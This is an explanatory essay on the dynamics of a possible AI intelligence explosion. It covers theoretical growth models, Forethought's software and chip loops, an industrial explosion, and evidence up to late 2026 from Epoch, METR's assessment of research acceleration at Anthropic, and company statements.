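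The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that this argument would still work if, instead of doubling in speed each time, the nth generation of computers were n² times as fast as the first. At that rate, if the first cycle takes two years, the series ends after about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the series never ends.

Solomonoff's example shows how important the minimum cycle length is, but it ignores some obvious problems. Each doubling of computing speed has taken more researchers and more money than the last, and a factory can't produce a new kind of chip the moment someone designs it.

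### Ord's four phases

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. In AI development, it can take decades to develop a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, months to improve how a model is trained, and seconds to rewrite the scaffold, the program that surrounds a model and manages its work. A model could rewrite its scaffold thousands of times a day, but this would soon stop helping unless the model also improved.

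If each cycle improves ability by a constant percentage, an explosion could go through four phases:

1. Human researchers do nearly all the work, and ability grows exponentially at the rate they can sustain.
2. AI takes over more of the work, and the generation time falls towards machine speed. The growth rate rises throughout this phase, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in the first phase.
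4. Ability approaches a ceiling, and the curve flattens into the top of an S.

Suppose each generation is 50% better than the last, and the generation time falls from a year in the first phase to a month in the third. Ability then grows by 50% a year in the first phase and about 130-fold a year in the third. This requires the percentage improvement to stay constant. If each generation added a fixed amount instead, ability would grow linearly in the third phase.

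The ceiling in the fourth phase could be at very different heights. Intelligence itself has limits, since even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments to learn some things and can't predict chaotic systems far ahead. But development could stall well before those limits because of constraints on silicon chips, neural networks, training data or available energy. Ord notes that discussions of RSI sometimes ignore these earlier constraints and assume an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence.

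The first three phases look like one of Hanson's transitions between growth modes, with an old exponential, a period of acceleration and a faster exponential. An AI that went through them would match the industrial revolution fairly well. It would match a series of transitions that approaches a singularity only if the generation time kept falling.

### Recursive gain

A growth curve doesn't show what causes the growth. A company could double its AI's ability every month by spending ever more money, without the AI contributing anything. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) instead proposes a test that examines the work behind each improvement.

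A system shows positive recursive gain if it helps produce a successor that is better at making further improvements. The successor must either make a comparable improvement with less work or a larger one with the same resources. Suppose a system used 1,000 hours of computing to find a 10% improvement in itself. If its successor can find another 10% in 900 hours, the gain is positive. If the successor needs 1,100 hours, AI has still got better, but improving it has become harder.

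Sunehag counts a process as RSI only if such gains continue from one generation to the next. This is much stricter than the broad definition.

The criterion also can be met for only a limited number of generations. If work comes in whole steps and the size of the improvement stays the same, a system that needs 1,000 steps can reduce its work at most 999 times before reaching a single step. If each generation halves the work, it can do so only nine times. The systems can continue only by making larger improvements or using more outside information.

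Recursive gain is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explosion. In Solomonoff's example, each doubling of computing speed takes the same amount of research, and the AIs doing the research finish it sooner each time only because they think faster, yet the example still ends in a singularity. Sunehag describes a simple search program that does show recursive gain over several rounds. It sorts a catalogue as it looks for words and keeps the sorted groups, so each round reduces the work needed for the next. Nobody would expect this program to cause an intelligence explosion.

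Sunehag also recommends counting human and machine work separately. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 hours of researchers' time and 100,000 hours of chip time available each week. An improvement that takes 20,000 researcher hours and 500,000 chip hours needs at least 20 weeks. If AI agents reduce the human work to 5,000 hours but double the chip time to a million hours, the minimum falls to 10 weeks. Further savings in human time won't lower it further, because chip time is now the constraint.

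### Three loops in AI development

How far and how fast AI can improve depends on which parts of its development it takes over. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the ways people use trained models. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and methods of making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and chip factories.

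| Loop | Main delay in each cycle | Estimated room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About a trillion-fold (10¹²) |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring a new design into factories and make enough chips | About a million-fold (10⁶) |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 100,000-fold (10⁵) with energy captured on Earth; another billion-fold with all the Sun's output |

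These figures are very rough. For software, Forethought assumes that the first AI as able as top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations to train, whereas a human brain learns with about 10²⁴. Matching the brain would make software 100,000 times more efficient, and Forethought guesses that it could become another ten million times more efficient after that. Existing types of chip might provide only a factor of 100 of the million-fold gain in chip technology, and the remaining factor of 10,000 would require approaching the Landauer limit.

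These ceilings determine how long the fast phases could last. A trillion-fold increase is about 40 doublings. If effective compute doubled every month, software could sustain Ord's third phase for a little over three years. Forethought thinks doublings could conceivably take as little as a day, in which case the same increase would take 40 days.

The loops would probably start in the order the table lists them. Software is entirely digital, and AI companies already have the data and access they need to automate their own work. Chip design depends more on specialists outside those companies, who pass on their knowledge in person, and chip production also requires capable robots. An explosion could run on software alone, on software and chip technology, or on all three loops. Forethought considers continued acceleration about as likely as not with software alone, but about 90% likely with all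 three, if regulation and other human obstacles are ignored.

If the software loop is too weak, the other loops could still cause an explosion, but it would start slowly. Forethought also describes a case in which software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, progress slows, and chip production later drives a second explosion. Someone who saw only the first explosion and the slowdown might wrongly conclude that the whole process had ended.

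### Robots building robots

The chip production loop needs mines, power stations and machine tools, so it is part of a larger industrial loop in which robots build robots and everything else that robots need. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates the speed of this larger loop from American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. By this estimate, a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years including construction delays.

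Today's economy grows much more slowly mainly because it can't manufacture workers. A new factory is of little use without people to staff it, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what their economy produces and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If robots could do all the work, the economy could put much more of its output into growth. Binder estimates that such an economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested half of its output.

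The calculation holds technology fixed. Twice as many robots and factories then produce twice as many new ones, so r is 1 and growth is exponential. Any improvement in the robots or factories would push growth above that rate. Combined with AI research, the industrial loop would also restore the link between extra output and extra researchers that the demographic transition broke.

The industrial loop would take time to start. Even if AI that could do all human cognitive work arrived tomorrow, there would be few robots and few of the machines needed to make them. Binder calculates that electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two.

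Energy also limits how fast the loop can eventually run. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 megajoules a day, it pays back its energy in ten days, so an economy that relies on such panels can't double in less than about a week. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* calculates that today's solar power stations take around a year to pay back their energy, longer than other major industries, but these stations are built to last for decades. The paper also describes a much lighter system that lasts only a year and pays back its energy in about ten days. Once factories and supply delays are included, this system could double in about 16 days.

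This is a limit for energy production, not a forecast for the economy. The design needs types of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and robots and chips have longer supply chains that may be harder to speed up. In the discussion of *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, a commenter writes that many people seem to expect slow growth in chip production to hold back the whole loop, but doubts that it would prevent a fast industrial explosion. The reply is that chips are only a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could compensate for long delays by building more chip factories. This reply is more convincing for an economy that has already reorganised for rapid growth than for the years just after automation begins.

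### Which loops would raise energy use?

The software loop could cause an intelligence explosion without the rise in energy use that accompanied fire, farming and industry, because better algorithms get more out of the same electricity.

The chip technology loop might or might not increase electricity use. More efficient chips do more computing per joule, so a company that replaced old chips with new ones that draw the same power would use no more electricity. It might use more if cheaper computing made AI more popular, but the feedback loop doesn't require that.

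The chip production loop would raise energy use, because more chips need more power. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that solar panels covering all the world's land would provide about 6 million gigawatts, roughly 130,000 times what all data centres used in 2024. That is close to Forethought's 100,000-fold ceiling for chip production on Earth.

The industrial loop would most clearly reproduce the earlier rise in energy use. If human energy use doubled every year, it would repeat its tenfold growth since 1850 in a little over three years. After three doublings, it would exceed the energy that all plants and other photosynthesisers now store. But covering all of Earth's land with solar panels would allow only about eight doublings from today's energy use, so even this loop would level off after a burst of growth unless it expanded into space.

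The loops most likely to come first are therefore the ones that could look least like earlier transitions in physical terms. If software improved explosively for a year and then reached its ceiling, AI could become far more capable before its energy use changed much.

### Bottlenecks and replies

All of these loops could stall if something they need stays scarce. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several possible shortages of computing, because AIs that do research need it to run (inference compute), to test ideas (experimental compute) and to train their successors (training compute). The model in which r equals 1 + λ − β includes only one kind of computing, and even Tadepalli's more detailed model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training.

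Experiments may be the most serious constraint. If a thousand AI researchers share computers that can run only ten experiments a week, another thousand won't help much. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace computing in AI laboratories. In its basic model, labour replaces computing easily, so many AI researchers could keep accelerating progress with a limited stock of computers. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour can hardly replace computing. The data on research computing and wages are limited, so the paper doesn't settle which model is right.

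One reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers can test their ideas on models of a fixed size, doubling efficiency doubles the number of experiments the same computers can run. But if they have to test ideas on models near the frontier, the computers may run no more experiments than before, because frontier models become more demanding as efficiency improves. AI researchers might also choose their experiments better, but it is hard to predict how much computing power that would save.

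Training time seems like a harder limit, since a model can't help build its successor until its own training is finished. But AI could speed up training as well. If each generation made training four times as efficient, the developer could halve the training time and still double the effective compute used for the next model. If the first run took three months, the next two would take 1.5 and 0.75 months, and an endless series of runs continuing this pattern would fit into six months.

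Ord expects the training time to reach a minimum instead, which would prevent the singularity but might not make much practical difference. Twenty generations of fourfold gains would use up the trillion-fold improvement that Forethought considers possible. If no generation could take less than a month, all twenty would still take less than two years. The assumption of constant fourfold gains is more questionable, because new ideas become harder to find. Developers can make some improvements in much less time by fine-tuning an existing model, but these gains are also limited unless the underlying model improves.

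Human labour could also be a bottleneck if AI can't do some tasks. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty in an otherwise automated economy, those freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. This argument is stronger for simple jobs than for expert ones. In AI research, the last tasks to need people might be choosing research directions or judging results, and an engineer freed from writing code may not be good at either.

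A shortage of computing power could also slow an explosion without preventing it. New chip factories would relieve the shortage but take years to build. Progress would then depend on the chip production and industrial loops, and would look more like the industrial revolution than the explosion Good imagined.

### The required features

A self-improving AI could share some features of earlier transitions but not others. In the table, a matching curve means at least a lasting increase in the growth rate, and a matching physical signature means a large increase in energy use.

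| Feature | Needed for a matching curve? | Needed for a matching physical signature? | Needed for a matching mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ability grows at a much higher percentage rate than before, and the higher rate lasts | Yes | No | No |
| The percentage growth rate keeps rising | Only for continued acceleration | No | No |
| Generation times add up to a finite total, while the gains add up without bound | Only for a singularity | No | No |
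| AI systems contribute to building their successors | No | No | Yes |
| Improvements speed up later progress without growth in outside inputs | No | No | Yes |
| Each successor makes comparable improvements with less work, or larger ones with the same resources | No | No | Only for RSI in Sunehag's strict sense |
| Total energy use rises severalfold because of AI | No | Yes | No |
| AI and robots build more chips, power stations and factories | Only if better software and chip designs can't sustain the growth | Not in principle, but it is the likeliest way to raise energy use that much | Only for a close match with farming, where extra output produced extra workers |

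## Do measurements up to late 2026 show these conditions being met?

AI systems clearly help to build their successors, so at least one of the required features is present. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how strong that help is. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded from a rough estimate that this feedback was probably still too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

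### A threshold of 15%

Their test is whether r is above 1, so that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the flow of further gains by more than 1%. Instead of assuming a single value of r, they add up the feedback along several paths:

- Better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find.
- Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. This is the core feedback loop.
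- More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more data and chips.

The strength of a path is the product of its steps. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability raises the flow of improvements by 0.3%. The core loop then contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the first path contributes 0.5, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues leave the third path out of their numerical estimate because money complicates the calculation, but they expect that path to work more slowly.

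To measure capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their estimate has three parts:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1% rise in effort eventually brings a 1% rise in efficiency.
2. A tenfold rise in training compute adds about 15 index points. They assume that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds as much.
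3. The effect of one extra index point on research effort is unknown, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

For the loop to sustain itself, each one-point gain in a model's score has to raise research effort by about 15%. That increase eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient, which adds about one more point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach that threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

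Between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic staff reported that a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would have been more than ninefold. At 9%, each extra point leads to about 0.56 of another, then 0.32, and so on, with the gains shrinking toward zero and adding about 1.3 points beyond the first.

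The comparison between 9% and 15% is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the threshold changes greatly depending on which one is used, even if research effort still triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | First stage of training, small models | 42% |
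| 2.5-fold | First stage of training, frontier models | 18% |
| 3-fold (the figure they use) | First stage of training | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9% would be enough, but the 9% figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and labour is only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of research costs, as one earlier study of model training found, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises total research effort by about 59%, or only 3% per point, which is a fifth of the threshold.

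An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to each point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company would be unlikely to increase that share so much if the models were of little use.

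Passing the test at one moment would not guarantee lasting acceleration either. Suppose two steps in training use the same amount of computing and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step comes to need almost no computing, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly improves at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as optimising code, but not at most of the work the economy needs.

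### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Naam points out in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that Anthropic's chart shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the work, but completing none of it autonomously.

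OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's own data show more modest results when its models work without human intervention. They succeeded on 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and on 80% of tasks that would take roughly 15 minutes. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could succeed 80% of the time on benchmark tasks that would take a person about three hours. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks and forecasts suggest, although he admits that the tasks are not the same.

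He also notes that OpenAI's July results were similar to the average for January to July, which suggests little improvement. This is weak evidence, because even if the task length had been doubling every four months, July's figure would have been only about 60% above the seven-month average, or 24 minutes instead of 15. Researchers may also have given the models harder tasks as the models improved.

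Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Counting labour as only a third of research effort would close much of this gap, so the disagreement may be more about how much researchers matter compared with computing power than about how useful AI is to researchers.

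Company statements since then have been more dramatic, but they don't measure the loop. *2027*, a personal newsletter by therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI rated a new model "High" for AI self-improvement in November. Such a rating would describe what the model can do, which is only one factor in how fast research goes.

### The public series

If AI were speeding up its own development, capability scores should rise faster. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch's index started rising faster in early 2024. But coding agents barely existed then, so AI's help with research is an unlikely cause. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Each index point represents roughly the same percentage gain in effective compute, so a steady rise in points corresponds to exponential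 growth in effective compute.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 revision, the horizon at a 50% success rate used to double every seven months, or grow 3.3-fold a year, but growth had sped up to about tenfold a year. According to the post, growth should slow again once reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, uses a sizeable share of computing power. If so, part of the acceleration came from moving computing power into a neglected method, which a company can do only once.

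The most recent horizons are also the least reliable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. At 80% success, the horizon was only 27 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least" 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR describing this as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. A lower bound can't show whether growth has sped up, because the trend might be slowing if the true value were 16 hours and would be accelerating sharply if it were 60.

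Public scores also omit models that companies use internally but haven't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see no change in pace apart from one jump at Mythos. The case for a recent acceleration depends on Anthropic's unreleased models.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing staff.

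METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, AI's help alone would have raised it by about 80%.

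Anthropic's published estimates were lower. The company wrote in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's system cards, which describe its tests of each model, give a speed-up of 1.5 or more for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher than the Haiku figure because it included newer unreleased models.

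METR separately reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The result deserves some weight because it surprised well-informed people. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. thezvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many forecasters then shortened their timelines. Their new forecasts are mostly responses to the same report, so they aren't further evidence for it.

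But outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but it means the public has to rely largely on METR's judgement.

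The index may also exaggerate how much AI is improving in general, because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in this conclusion.

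Staff surveys gave far larger numbers. Employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited earlier research on how badly people calibrate such answers. Even a true twelvefold gain in labour productivity would raise total research effort only about 2.3 times if labour is a third of that effort.

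METR's finding is compatible with the conclusion that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose each index point leads to another half a point, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. These additions total one point, so every point that comes from more staff or computing becomes two. A loop with half the strength it needs to sustain itself can therefore double the pace of progress, moving it to a faster but steady rate for as long as the outside inputs keep growing.

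Those inputs are still growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but compute kept growing, so nobody has observed what AI can do with fixed inputs. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion) summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel instead expects models to improve at AI research as they did at mathematics, where they went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous problems within a few years.

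### Why a few years of growth can't settle the matter

Better data would narrow the range of estimates but wouldn't show whether growth is heading for a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord explains that this depends on how growth behaves at every future level of ability, and measurements cover only the levels AI has already reached.

A process can pass the 1% test permanently, with growth that keeps accelerating, and still never reach a singularity. Ord gives the example of an ability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the ability would be about 310 times greater after a year, but it would remain finite at every later date. Conversely, a process that fails the test today might pass it later and then accelerate enough to reach a singularity.

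Ord still counts a pass as evidence for an explosion and a failure as evidence against one, but only as limited evidence, especially near the threshold. In a model where r stays constant, ability that grows at 30% a year would become infinite in about 67 years if r were 1.05, but never if r were 0.95. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ by much more than these two values of r do.

A further problem is that some measures can become infinite without general intelligence doing so. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of making a mistake in each hour of work, and this falls by two percentage points a year. The average time between mistakes is 10 hours at first, then 12.5, about 17, 25 and 50 hours in the following years, and it becomes infinite after five years. These values follow the hyperbola 50/(5 − t), where t is the number of years since the start. The measure becomes infinite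 only because the system stops making mistakes at one kind of work.

Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. A model with an infinite horizon could reliably do the benchmark's kinds of task at any length, but it might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity. A longer horizon also doesn't necessarily shorten the time needed to build the next model, since the horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can do, not how fast it does them.

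Effective compute has a similar weakness. Unlimited effective compute would solve many problems, but Ord doubts that current methods would turn it into skill at tasks with no clear way to rate the results. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers, and METR also found the doubled pace on tasks of this kind.

### How long is a generation?

A singularity requires generation times that shrink towards zero, but companies publish very little about them. The best clue comes from METR's assessment. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October 2026, so new models came one or two months apart.

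This doesn't mean that a generation takes one or two months, because training runs can overlap. If a company starts a six-month run every month, it eventually finishes a model every month, but no model can help design a successor until its own run ends. One of the three models may also have contributed little to the next. To measure the generation time, an outsider would need to know when each model began doing useful research, which later model benefited from that research, and when that later model was ready to do research itself.

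The spacing of the three models also doesn't establish that generation times are falling. The reported dates are too vague to tell whether the second gap was shorter than the first, and two gaps would be too few to show a trend. According to therandomarchivist, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October that AI was already improving the company's training and release speed. His statement is consistent with shorter generations but is not a measurement of them.

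### Evidence for each feature

| Required feature | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI ability grows at a much higher rate than before, and the higher rate lasts | Some evidence for a doubled rate at Anthropic; about a year of data, too little to show that it lasts |
| The percentage growth rate keeps rising | Rises around early 2024 and late 2025, the first probably not caused by AI; no evidence of a continuing rise |
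| Generation times add up to a finite total while gains grow without bound | Impossible to establish from a finite period |
| AI systems contribute to building their successors | Strong evidence for |
| Improvements speed up later progress without growth in outside inputs | Weak evidence against; compute and research spending are still growing |
| Each successor makes comparable improvements with less work, or larger ones with the same resources | No public data |
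| Total energy use rises severalfold because of AI | Evidence against so far, since all data centres together used well under 1% of humanity's energy in 2024 |
| AI and robots build more chips, power stations and factories | Not covered by any of these measurements |

Companies could fill some of these gaps with little effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The answers would help show whether AI labour can make up for scarce chips. Cunningham and colleagues also found no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI models for research, and want the companies to publish this figure. Ord proposes that governments require frontier companies to report their generation times, both for the first stage of training and for the reinforcement learning that follows.
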